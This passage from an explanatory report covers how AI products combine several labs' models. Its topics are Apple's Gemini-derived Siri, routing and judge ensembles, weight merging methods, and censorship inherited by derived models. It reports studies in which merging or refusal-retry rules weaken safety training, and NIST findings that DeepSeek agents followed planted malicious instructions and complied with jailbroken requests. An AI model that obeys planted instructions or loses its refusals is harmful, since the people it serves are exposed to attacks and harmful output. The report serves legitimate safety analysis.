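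Google owns the data centre, but Apple controls the software that handles the requests. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices will trust only server software that Apple has approved with a cryptographic signature. The servers use confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while it is in use, so the machine's operator cannot read it. The servers are also meant to keep no data after answering a request.

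Apple did not want to rely on that technique alone, so it added other protections. It keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered one. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires components from at least two independent suppliers to attest to the software. Apple also promised to publish the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

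In June the system was still incomplete, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period. 9to5Mac argues that even with those protections, users must take more on trust with this setup than with Apple's own servers, because it is new and may have undiscovered weaknesses. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud*, reports that iOS, the iPhone's operating system, asks users for permission before using features that send data to Google Cloud.

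Outside researchers can use the published software to check Apple's privacy claims. They would need different evidence, such as training records, to find out which of the models' behaviours came from Gemini.

### Who decides how Siri behaves?

Apple has the final say over Siri's tone and safety rules. It did the post-training, wrote its own list of sensitive topics, and uses separate guardrail models to enforce its limits in different languages. It also asked native speakers to try to provoke harmful answers. Siri gets current information from Apple's own knowledge service, and Federighi said Google Search is not the foundation of the system.

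Google may also have had some influence. In *Apple can ‘tweak’ Google Gemini to fit its new Siri vision*, Smith relays an account in The Information from an unnamed person involved in the project. This person said Apple can ask Google to change aspects of Gemini and can also fine-tune Gemini so that it answers the way Apple prefers. They added that when a user says they feel lonely, the new Siri would reply more fully and conversationally, as ChatGPT and Gemini do.

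If that account is right, Apple based its idea of a good answer partly on other labs' products. Distillation could also have unintentionally carried some of Google's choices into Apple's models. Apple's later training and guardrails may have removed some of these influences, but Apple has not published a comparison that would reveal them.

### What Apple has released

Apple released the new Siri to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). On 26 October, iOS 27.2 added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. It also added support for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated content, to Apple's photo and image-making apps, according to The Free Press Journal's *iOS 27.2 Released*.

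Many iPhone owners still cannot use the new Siri. Libnanews' *iOS 27.2* (2026) notes that as of 9 November it was unavailable in the European Union and mainland China, and that some phones able to run iOS 27 are too old for Apple Intelligence. On its *macOS 27* page, Apple blames the delay in Europe on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates large technology platforms.

Apple also left some promised abilities out of the September release. In November it was testing iOS 27.3, which lets Siri do more inside Apple's apps and answer questions about a user's health data. International Business Times expected a public release in December, with daily limits on cloud features (*Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta 2 With Smarter Siri AI*).

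### Products that use several labs' models

Siri also uses software that Apple calls the System Orchestrator to choose a model for each request. It sends the request to a model on the device or on a server, depending on how complex the request is and what personal information is needed. A request to set a timer can stay on the phone, while a request to plan a trip from several emails may go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

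Software that chooses a model in this way is called a router. Apple's router chooses between Apple's own models, but a product can also route requests to models from competing labs. Siri had a link to OpenAI's ChatGPT before the Google deal, and TidBITS reported that the deal would not replace that link.

Routing is cheap because only one model answers each request, but the router has to predict which model will do best before any of them has answered. With fallback, the product calls one model first and calls another if the first fails. A product can also send the same request to several models and have a judge, usually another model, choose the best answer or combine them. Judging provides more answers to choose from, but the developer has to pay for all of them as well as for the judge.

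Microsoft has used several of these methods in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Copilot relied mainly on OpenAI's models until September 2025, when Microsoft began letting customers choose Anthropic's Claude models in Researcher, a Copilot tool that writes reports from web pages and a company's own files. At first, Claude ran outside the systems Microsoft manages, so choosing it also meant sending data to another company's environment.

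In March 2026 Microsoft added two features to Researcher that use OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same task. With Critique, one lab's model researches and drafts the report, and the other lab's model reviews it before the user sees it. With Council, a model from each lab writes a complete report, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree and differ. Council makes it easier to see what each lab's model contributed, because the user can read both reports.

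### When two models make the same mistake

A second model helps most when it gets different questions wrong from the first. Suppose a product uses two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions, so at least one is right on 91%.

Now suppose the second model fails on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, perhaps because both learned from similar websites. Both models then fail on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of questions, and at least one is right on the other 82%. Each model is as accurate as before, but the second can now add at most 12 percentage points, down from 21.

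The product reaches 82% only if its judge always picks the right answer when either model gives it. Out of 1,000 questions in this second case, both models are right on 580, exactly one is right on 240 and neither is right on 180. If the judge picks the right answer on three quarters of the 240 split questions, which is 180, the product gets 580 + 180 = 760 right, or 76%. If the judge chooses at random, the product gets 700 right, no better than using one model.

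Studies suggest that shared errors are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option test would agree only a third of the time.

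Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, which is a reason to combine models from different labs. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A product developer that combines the best models from two labs may therefore get less variety than it expects.

The 60% in that study is how often two wrong answers matched, while the 60% in the invented example is how often the second model fails when the first does. Combining them shows how much a user should trust an answer that both models give. Of the 180 questions that both models get wrong, they would give the same wrong answer on 108. They would also agree on the 580 that both get right. About 16% of their shared answers would therefore be wrong, which is better than one model's 30% error rate, but agreement is still far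 from proof that an answer is right.

Judges can share these weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A judge from one of the competing labs may therefore favour that lab's answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. The study also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Both studies tested older models, so their exact figures may not apply to current products.

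Distillation could add to the problem. Four of Apple's models learned from Gemini's outputs, so if one gives a wrong answer, another may be more likely than an unrelated model to repeat it.

### When one model refuses

The way a product combines models also affects its safety. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and model B refuses 80%. To avoid annoying users, the developer has the product try the other model whenever one refuses. The product then refuses a harmful request only if both models do. If their refusals are independent, it refuses 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of harmful requests, fewer than either model would alone.

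A developer could create this problem by accident. Fallback is a sensible way to handle a server failure or a model that takes too long to reply, but simple software may treat a refusal as a failure too. The developer can avoid this by retrying after technical errors but accepting a refusal as final.

A stricter product might answer only if both models accept the request. A harmful request then gets through only when A and B both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the time.

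The stricter rule also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose A refuses 4% of them and B refuses 2%, again independently. The table compares the rules for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Use only model A | 50 | 40 |
| Use only model B | 200 | 20 |
| Pick one model at random for each request | 125 | 30 |
| Retry a refused request on the other model | 240 | About 1 |
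| Answer only if both models accept | 10 | About 59 |

In practice the two models would probably tend to refuse the same requests, but that makes little difference to this comparison. However much their refusals overlap, the product that retries would refuse 75% to 80% of harmful requests, and the product that needs both models to accept would refuse 95% to 100%.

The rule for combining models can matter as much as the models. Replacing model B with model A would cut the number of harmful requests answered from 200 to 50. Keeping both models, but requiring both to accept a request instead of retrying refused requests with the other model, would cut the number from 240 to 10.

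## Can the weights of two finished models be merged into one?

Two finished models can usually be merged into one if they started from the same base model, but usually not otherwise. A merge leaves only one model to run, unlike a product that calls two labs' models. Merging needs no further training and can run on ordinary processors, but it requires both sets of weights, which rules out models that another lab keeps closed.

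### Adding up what each model learned

Take again the two copies of one base model, one fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) on medicine and the other on law. To merge them, a developer can first work out what each copy learned by subtracting the base model's weights:

τ_A = θ_A − θ_0

Here θ_0 is the list of the base model's weights and θ_A is the medical model's list. Subtracting θ_0 from θ_A gives τ_A, the medical model's task vector. If a weight was 1.0 in the base model and 1.4 after the medical training, its entry in the task vector is 0.4.

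Real task vectors have billions of entries, but three are enough to show how the methods differ. In this example, the medical training changed three weights by A = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), and the legal training changed the same three by B = (−0.3, −0.4, 0).

Averaging the two models is the same as adding half of each task vector to the base:

θ_merged = (θ_A + θ_B) / 2 = θ_0 + (A + B) / 2

The combined change is (0.05, −0.3, 0.05). Both kinds of training lowered the second weight, so the average lowers it too. But they moved the first weight in opposite directions, so averaging nearly cancels the largest change the medical training made.

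Task arithmetic lets the developer choose how much of each task vector to add:

θ_merged = θ_0 + λ_A·A + λ_B·B

Setting both multipliers to 0.5 gives the average again. Setting both to 1 gives (0.1, −0.6, 0.1), which strengthens the change the two models share but barely changes the first weight. A developer can also use a negative multiplier to subtract an unwanted behaviour.

Large multipliers can badly damage a model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) applied more than 100% of the changes that turn the base version of Google's Gemma-3-12B into its instruction-tuned version, which is post-trained to act as an assistant. The official instruction-tuned model scored 77% on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys exact instructions such as a minimum word count. Doubling the changes reduced the score to about 10%.

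### When the changes conflict

TIES, a method from 2023, tries to stop opposing changes from cancelling out. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total as the winning direction. It then averages only the changes that go in that direction:

s_i = sign(Σ_k τ_k,i)

merged change to weight i = the average of the changes τ_k,i whose sign is s_i

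In these formulas, τ_k,i is the change that model k made to weight i, after the smaller changes have gone.

If TIES keeps the two largest changes in each example, A becomes (0.4, −0.2, 0) and B stays the same. For the first weight, 0.4 − 0.3 is positive, so TIES keeps the 0.4 and ignores the −0.3. Both models lowered the second weight, so TIES averages −0.2 and −0.4. The result is (0.4, −0.3, 0).

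The merged model now keeps the medical model's biggest change in full but loses the legal model's change to the same weight. If that lost change was important for legal work, the merged model will be worse at it. TIES treats larger changes as more important, but size is only a rough guide, since a longer training run can produce larger changes that are no more useful.

DARE reduces conflicts by deleting changes at random. It drops each change with probability p and enlarges the rest to make up for the loss:

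τ' = m × τ / (1 − p), where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

With p = 0.5, DARE might drop the second entry of A and double the others, giving (0.8, 0, 0.2). Over many random draws, each change keeps its original size on average. If p is 0.9, DARE keeps about 10% of each model's changes, so it keeps both models' changes to the same weight only about 1% of the time. Developers often apply DARE first and then use TIES to resolve the remaining conflicts, a combination called DARE-TIES.

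Another approach, Fisher-weighted averaging, estimates how strongly each weight affects a model's predictions and counts the more sensitive model's change more heavily in the average. If the first weight has a sensitivity of 9 in the medical model and 1 in the legal model, the combined change is (9 × 0.4 + 1 × −0.3) / 10 = 0.33. Sensitivity is a better measure of importance than size, but the estimate depends on the text the developer uses. Ordinary medical text may reveal little about which weights make the model refuse a dangerous request.

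### Why unrelated models can't simply be averaged

Two networks can do exactly the same job with their parts in a different order. The problem appears in a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden units, which are small calculating elements between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight, applies a function called ReLU and multiplies the result by an output weight. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0.

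Network P computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. If x is 3, it gives 3 − 0 = 3, and if x is −3, it gives 0 − 3 = −3. Network Q is the same network with its two hidden units swapped, so it also computes x.

| Network | Unit 1: input weight, output weight | Unit 2: input weight, output weight | Output when x is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 3 |
| Q | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Average of P and Q | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

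The averaged model outputs 0 for every input, even though both originals were perfect. This happens because averaging combined P's first unit with Q's first unit, and those units do opposite jobs.

The n hidden units in a layer can be arranged in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1). Ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, and layers in large language models have thousands of units. Two labs that start from different random weights have essentially no chance of ending up with the same order in every layer.

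Copies of the same base model inherit its order, so they avoid this problem. They also tend to stay close together. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much averaging can hurt two such models:

loss of the averaged model ≤ average of the two models' losses + (K / 8) × d²

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, K is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve, and d is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance makes the last term four times as large. The formula gives only a worst case, so two distant models might still merge well, but the developer can be less sure of it.

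A shared base may therefore not be enough for a merge to work if one company has changed its copy heavily. Cursor's Composer models, for example, could be hard to merge with a lightly fine-tuned copy of Kimi K2.5. Cursor and Harvey couldn't count on a shared base, because they started from different Kimi models.

### Ways round different designs

Averaging also requires every weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other. A model with 60 layers has no counterpart for the last 20 layers of a model with 80. Models from different labs usually have different vocabularies too. Token number 500 might stand for "cat" in one model and "import" in another, so averaging the numbers that represent token 500 would mix two unrelated meanings.

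If the designs match and only the order of the units differs, a developer can reorder one model's units to match the other's before averaging. In the small example, swapping Q's units back makes it identical to P, and the average computes x again. For larger networks, software compares what the units do and looks for the best overall match. Song and Zheng note that signals inside the merged network can still have the wrong statistical spread after matching, and that rescaling them helps. Matching can't help much when the models solve a problem in different ways, because some units will have no real counterpart.

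Developers can also stack layers from different models instead of blending them. Hobbyists call the result a "frankenmerge". In April 2026 the independent engineer Kyle Hessling built one by stacking 64 layers from two fine-tuned models, as Shah (2026) reported in *Frankenstein AI outperforms rival models*. One model was based on Alibaba's Qwen and trained to imitate the reasoning style of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The other was trained on data connected to Zhipu AI's GLM. Hessling thus combined work derived from several labs without their involvement.

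Hessling had to fine-tune the stacked model afterwards because it produced garbled code. Shah reports that the finished 18-billion-parameter model beat a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba across 40 tests. But when a tester asked the stacked model to program a simple Snake game, it reasoned for forty minutes and reached its output limit without producing working code. It isn't surprising that the join caused trouble, because the layers in the second half had never learned to work with the output of the first half.

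A developer can also fuse models through their outputs, by giving the same text to several models, combining their predictions for the next token, and training a new model to match the combination. If one model gives a token a probability of 80% and another gives it 60%, the target might be 70%. This method, distillation with more than one teacher, works across different model designs, although the developer must first match up the vocabularies. It takes more computation than merging because it involves training.

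### What merging can gain

According to Song and Zheng, merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The developer still has to choose the multipliers and the share of changes to keep, and the best settings may differ between layers.

Evolutionary merging automates this choice. A program merges the models using many different settings, tests the results, varies the settings of the best ones, and repeats. Sakana AI, a lab in Tokyo, used the method in 2024 to combine a Japanese-language model with models trained for mathematics in English. The merged model could solve maths problems in Japanese. The program selects for whatever the developer tests, so if the test contains only maths problems, it can still choose settings that weaken the model's refusals.

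Hu and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using models of up to 27 billion parameters from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They merged each instruction-tuned model with its own base model in different proportions to try to undo the overconfidence that post-training tends to cause. On a set of difficult science questions, post-training raised Gemma models' average confidence in their answers from about 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

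The table gives their results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. The confidence gap is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy on that test, in percentage points.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | MMLU-Pro (%) | Confidence gap | Instruction-following on IFEval (%) | Hard maths problems (%) |
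|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4 | 2 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 40% | 44.3 | 22 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 100% | 39.8 | 53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

The 40% merge scores higher than both parent models on MMLU-Pro and is much less overconfident than the instruction-tuned model. But it follows instructions only about half as well and solves far fewer maths problems, so it would make a poor assistant. The 90% merge looks like a better compromise. It gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro and narrows the confidence gap by 10 points, while losing about one point on each of the other tests.

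Larger models benefited more from merging. The best merges of Gemma's 12- and 27-billion-parameter models scored more than 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the instruction-tuned versions, but the best merges of the smallest models gained very little. In each case, a single company had made both models. Merging models that two companies trained separately is a harder test, because their task vectors are more likely to conflict.

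### What merging can do to safety training

The 90% merge looks much worse on ToxiGen, a safety test that Hu and colleagues also ran. The test is based on hateful statements about social groups, and a higher score is safer. The instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 86.4 and its base scored 43.2. Mixing in 10% of the base cut the score to 58.2, erasing about two thirds of the improvement from post-training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3.

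These scores may not measure toxic writing directly, although the study describes the test that way. Gemma's base model and the three merges closest to it all scored exactly 43.2. Four models would be unlikely to write equally toxic text, but they could easily get the same score by giving the same answer to every yes-or-no question. The merges may therefore have lost some of their ability to recognise hateful statements, or to answer in the right format, without writing more toxic text.

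The same study found little change on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Gemma's instruction-tuned model scored 56.4 and the 90% merge scored 58.3. This is weak evidence that merging is safe. The base model scored 56.2, so post-training had hardly changed this knowledge, and a model can lose its refusals without any change in its score on a test like this.

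Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public and no merge is less safe than the base. Their figures don't quite support the second claim, since every Qwen merge scored slightly lower than the base on ToxiGen and most scored slightly worse on WMDP. A product developer would care more about how a merge compares with the instruction-tuned model, which the developer would otherwise have offered to customers.

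Hammoud and colleagues had already found in 2024, in a paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, that one unsafe model can make a merged model unsafe. Later papers disagree about what that study tested. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, write that the merged models became unsafe even when each part was safe on its own. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, describe a merge of aligned models with a misaligned one, which fits the subtitle better. The study is therefore good evidence that an unsafe model can make a merge unsafe, but not that safe models become unsafe when combined.

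Hammoud and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which was to treat safety as another skill that the merged model had to keep. They generated examples of safe behaviour and chose merging proportions that did well on both those examples and the main task.

### Refusing harm and recognising it

A merge can also preserve one part of safety training and destroy another. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B model to grade how harmful a medical request was, from 0 to 3, and another to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguised them. They then merged the copies in equal parts using four methods, including SLERP, which blends two sets of weights along a curve instead of a straight line.

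| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Disguised harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged by SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merged by DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

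The merged models kept most of the refusals but almost none of the grading. If the four grades were equally common, random guessing would score about 25%. The merged models scored lower than that, so they probably often refused or answered in the wrong form instead of choosing a wrong grade.

The task vectors from the two kinds of training were almost at right angles, so the training did not push the weights in opposite directions overall. But the changes from the refusal training were four to five times as large in each layer, partly because it used about 29 times as many examples. Where the two models' changes to a weight went in opposite directions, TIES chose the refusal model's direction 73.5% of the time. The three-weight example showed the same weakness of TIES on a smaller scale.

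Size explains the results of plain averaging less completely, because averaging halves both sets of changes. Half of the refusal training was apparently enough to produce refusals, but half of the grading training did not produce correct grades. When the team repeated the experiment with equal numbers of training examples, averaging still reduced grading accuracy to 10.5%. DARE-TIES now favoured grading over refusal, with 20.0% of grades correct but only 29.2% of the disguised harmful requests refused.

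This was a small study of one small model, but it shows why a refusal rate alone can mislead. The TIES merge no longer distinguishes a mildly risky medical request from a very dangerous one, and it refuses about a quarter of harmless requests, yet it would look safe to a developer who only counted refusals.

### Using merging to restore safety

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. Merging is an easy way to reduce this damage if the developer still has a safer version of the model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a fine-tuned model with the version from just before fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety and also improves performance on the new task. The developer needs no extra safety data, which is useful because labs rarely release the data they used for safety training.

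In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) repair only the layers that seem to have drifted. They make a separate "safe" model by training the original on up to 2,500 examples of safe answers to harmful requests. For each layer, they also subtract the unaligned base model's weights from the aligned model's to estimate the direction in which safety training moved the weights.

For each layer, the method then compares the fine-tuning changes with that direction. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. If the similarity falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method blends in the safe model's changes:

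merged change = α × (fine-tuning change) + (1 − α) × (safe model's change)

With α = 0.7, a fine-tuning change of 0.5 and a safe change of −0.1 combine to 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. Layers above the threshold keep their fine-tuning changes in full. The estimated direction is imperfect because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the subtraction can't separate these skills from safety.

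The repair worked well in the team's tests. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on school maths raised its maths score from 73.8% to 78.2%, but also raised the share of harmful answers on the DirectHarm test from 11.3% to 28.3%. After the merge, the model scored 78.5% on maths and gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time, less often than the original. The repair was incomplete for the older Llama-2-7B, whose harmful share rose from 5.0% to 27.8% after fine-tuning and fell to 7.5% after the merge.

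Choosing layers by the direction of their changes was essential. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by the size of the changes instead, Llama-3.1's maths score fell to 42.1% and its harmful answers fell only to 17.4%. Large changes often contained the new maths skill, so undoing them removed it.

### Setting a safety limit on the merge

Roy and colleagues build safety into the merge itself. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an instruction-tuned model and searches for the change δ that minimises a total penalty:

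penalty = Σ_k w_k × (distance from δ to model k's changes)² + a × (movement in safety-sensitive directions)² + b × (shortfall below the safety target)²

The first term keeps the merged model close to the models that contribute to it, and w_k sets how much each one counts. The team finds the safety-sensitive directions for the second term by checking which weights most affect the model's responses to safety-related prompts. The third term applies only if a safety score falls below a target. If the starting model scores 0.90 and the developer wants to keep 95% of that, the target is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 incurs no penalty, while one that scores 0.84 incurs a penalty of b × 0.015². The numbers a and b set how much safety counts relative to the other goals.

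The team merged a safety-tuned model with specialist models in five model families. For Meta's Llama-3 8B, the results were:

| Model | Toxic answers (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | 18.4 | 73.5 |
| Safety-tuned model | 6.1 | 69.2 |
| Specialist 1 | 25.8 | 79.1 |
| Specialist 2 | 24.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 78.4 |
| TIES | 17.6 | 78.2 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 77.4 |
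| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 79.6 |

The plain average was nearly as toxic as the specialists, so including a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe result. AlignMerge came close to the safety-tuned model on toxicity and to the better specialist on reasoning. Removing its penalty on safety-sensitive directions raised the share of toxic answers to 14.7%, and removing its safety target instead raised it to 13.9%.

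AlignMerge also did well on the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how clearly the model's internal signals separate safe from unsafe behaviour. This is weaker evidence than the toxicity rate, because the method uses the same index as its safety target.

The comparison with SafeMERGE may not be quite fair either. Roy and colleagues describe SafeMERGE as replacing a drifted layer's changes with those of the safe model, but the actual method, from Djuhera and colleagues, blends the two. If the test used the replacement version, it would have discarded more of the specialists' skills than blending does.

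### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues mixed in weights from before post-training, and their models became less safe on ToxiGen. Djuhera and colleagues mixed in weights from a model with extra safety training, and theirs became safer. Each merge moved the model towards the one added, so merging with an earlier version can make a model safer or less safe, depending on whether that version had already been through safety training.

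No merging method was safest in every study. TIES produced fewer toxic answers than plain averaging in the AlignMerge tests. Djuhera and colleagues found that TIES repaired Llama-2 after maths training but not after medical training, and that it also failed on Llama-3.1 and two Qwen models. Simple weighted averaging gave them the most consistent results. The mixed results for TIES make sense if it tends to favour whichever model changed more, because the larger changes may come from safety training in one case and specialist training in another.

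Some of the remaining difference arises because the tests measure different things. DirectHarm measures harmful answers, WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, and the grading test in the study by Choudhary and colleagues measures judgement, so a merge can do well on one and badly on another. The main SafeMERGE results don't include how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from excessive caution. The models' high maths scores don't rule this out, because they show only that the models still answer maths questions.

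The researchers in the SafeMERGE and harm-grading experiments trained the fine-tuned models themselves, so they knew what had gone into each one. A company that merges in another organisation's fine-tuned model may not have that information. A contributed model can pass safety tests by itself and still contain flaws that appear only after merging, according to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026). The company therefore has to test the merged model for safety even if every model in it has already passed.

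## Which values and habits pass from the other lab's model into the product?

A product developer can inherit another lab's values through the weights or outputs of that lab's model. If the developer trains further on released weights, its product starts with every habit the original model had and keeps each one until later training changes it. If the developer instead trains its own model on the other model's outputs, it inherits only the habits that its model learns from those outputs.

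Political censorship is the most studied inherited trait, partly because it is easy to trace. A refusal to discuss the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square is a much better clue to a model's origin than a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, which nearly all models share. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) calls restrictions that most labs share "global censorship" and those that reflect one developer's policies "local censorship".

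### Censorship in the original models

Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public in China to follow "socialist core values". A 2024 standard added pass marks, which Ito and Takaguchi (2025) describe in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Each test uses at least 300 questions.

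A lab can meet these targets by filtering answers on its website or by training the model to avoid certain topics. Another company that downloads the model doesn't get the website filter, but it does get the effects of the training, because they are in the weights.

A model's answers on its maker's website can be a poor guide to those of the version a product developer downloads. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested both versions of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking. The downloadable version repeated Chinese government positions on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The website version, which could search the internet, gave balanced answers on both subjects. On some other questions, the website version began an answer from international sources, then replaced it with a refusal.

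Naseh and colleagues measured censorship in R1, a model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and another AI model, and removed any that at least one of three comparison models flagged as harmful. They needed this filter because an existing set of questions about China was a bad test. Many of its questions asked for something dangerous, so OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of the set.

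About 10,030 of the remaining questions triggered censorship in R1. It refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, which a test that only counted refusals would have missed.

The US government has also tested DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that three of them repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting round safety training, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

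The announcement also promotes American AI, and in it the commerce secretary says that American AI "dominates". The tests covered only DeepSeek's own models, and another company's training may remove a habit or add one. A parent model's score is therefore a reason to test a product built on it, but cannot replace that test.

### Japanese models built on Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi did test such models. They put 300 politically sensitive questions, in Chinese, to 25 open models, including four that Japanese companies had made by training Alibaba's Qwen further. They then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" (a refusal) and "as an AI language model" (a hedge). The Qwen average in the table is calculated from their results for each model.

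| Models | Number tested | Average share of answers refused or hedged (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese models | 17 | 40.7 | 0 to 67.0 |
| Qwen models only | 9 | 54.2 | 29.7 to 67.0 |
| Japanese models built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7 | 0 to 35.7 |
| Meta's Llama models | 4 | 5.8 | 0 to 21.3 |

The four Japanese models refused or hedged about four fifths less often than the Qwen models, but their rates varied. Two never did so, one did so on 11% of questions, and one did so on 35.7%, more often than either of the two smallest Qwen models. Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four, so readers cannot compare each one with its exact parent.

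The developers had continued pretraining all four models on Japanese text, so that step alone does not explain why only two of them lost the trait. Later fine-tuning might explain the difference, but companies rarely publish the details.

Counting refusal phrases can overstate how much a product inherits from the other lab's model. Some of the questions were requests for help spreading false information, which a model might refuse for ordinary safety reasons. One of the Llama models refused 21.3% of the questions, nearly twice the Japanese models' average, although it was not subject to Chinese training rules.

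The method can also miss inherited censorship. One Japanese model, asked about organising separatist activity in Taiwan, replied that this violates China's constitution and that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. The published translation contains no refusal phrase, so the test would probably have counted the reply as a normal answer.

### The same product in different languages

The companies' customers would mostly ask questions in Japanese. Colville and colleagues used Japanese to ask a Qwen-based model from the Japanese company ABEJA about human rights in Xinjiang, and at one point it answered in Chinese. It listed the allegations of abuse alongside the Chinese government's denials, and one answer described the model as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government".

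The wording of the question also changed the model's answer. When the researchers used the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japan's control of them, but when they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it claimed the islands had belonged to China since ancient times.

NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek's V3 model. When asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but when the question had a stray apostrophe in "its", it stated China's official position. On some sensitive subjects, it repeated China's official position in English but gave more balanced answers in Malay and Indonesian. On China's international reputation, however, its Malay and Indonesian answers were entirely positive.

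Perhaps the later training covered only some languages and phrasings, and the model fell back on its original habits elsewhere. A developer that tests only a few well-known questions in one language could easily miss these habits.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including the original Chinese labs, and found none completely free of Chinese government messaging. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the work. The study is qualitative, and the researchers repeated a question three times only when they doubted the first answer. It is good evidence that the messaging can survive retraining, but it gives no rate to compare with Ito and Takaguchi's.

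Weaker evidence comes from a test in which the researchers started a Qwen model's reasoning with a sentence about needing to remember its training on what to say about China, then let the model continue. The model listed rules such as keeping the answer positive. A commentary published by CEPA, a think tank, calls these "internal directives", but the model may have made up a plausible list to fit the opening it received.

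CEPA also attributes 9.5 million downloads in two months and about 2,800 derivative models to the whole Qwen family. In the original study, those figures are for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the family reaches further than the commentary suggests.

A slant in the finished product may also come from the product's developer. Colville and colleagues tested a Qwen-based model from a university in the United Arab Emirates. In English, it described abuses in prisons the UAE ran in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had little reason to train that difference into the model.

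### Removing the censorship

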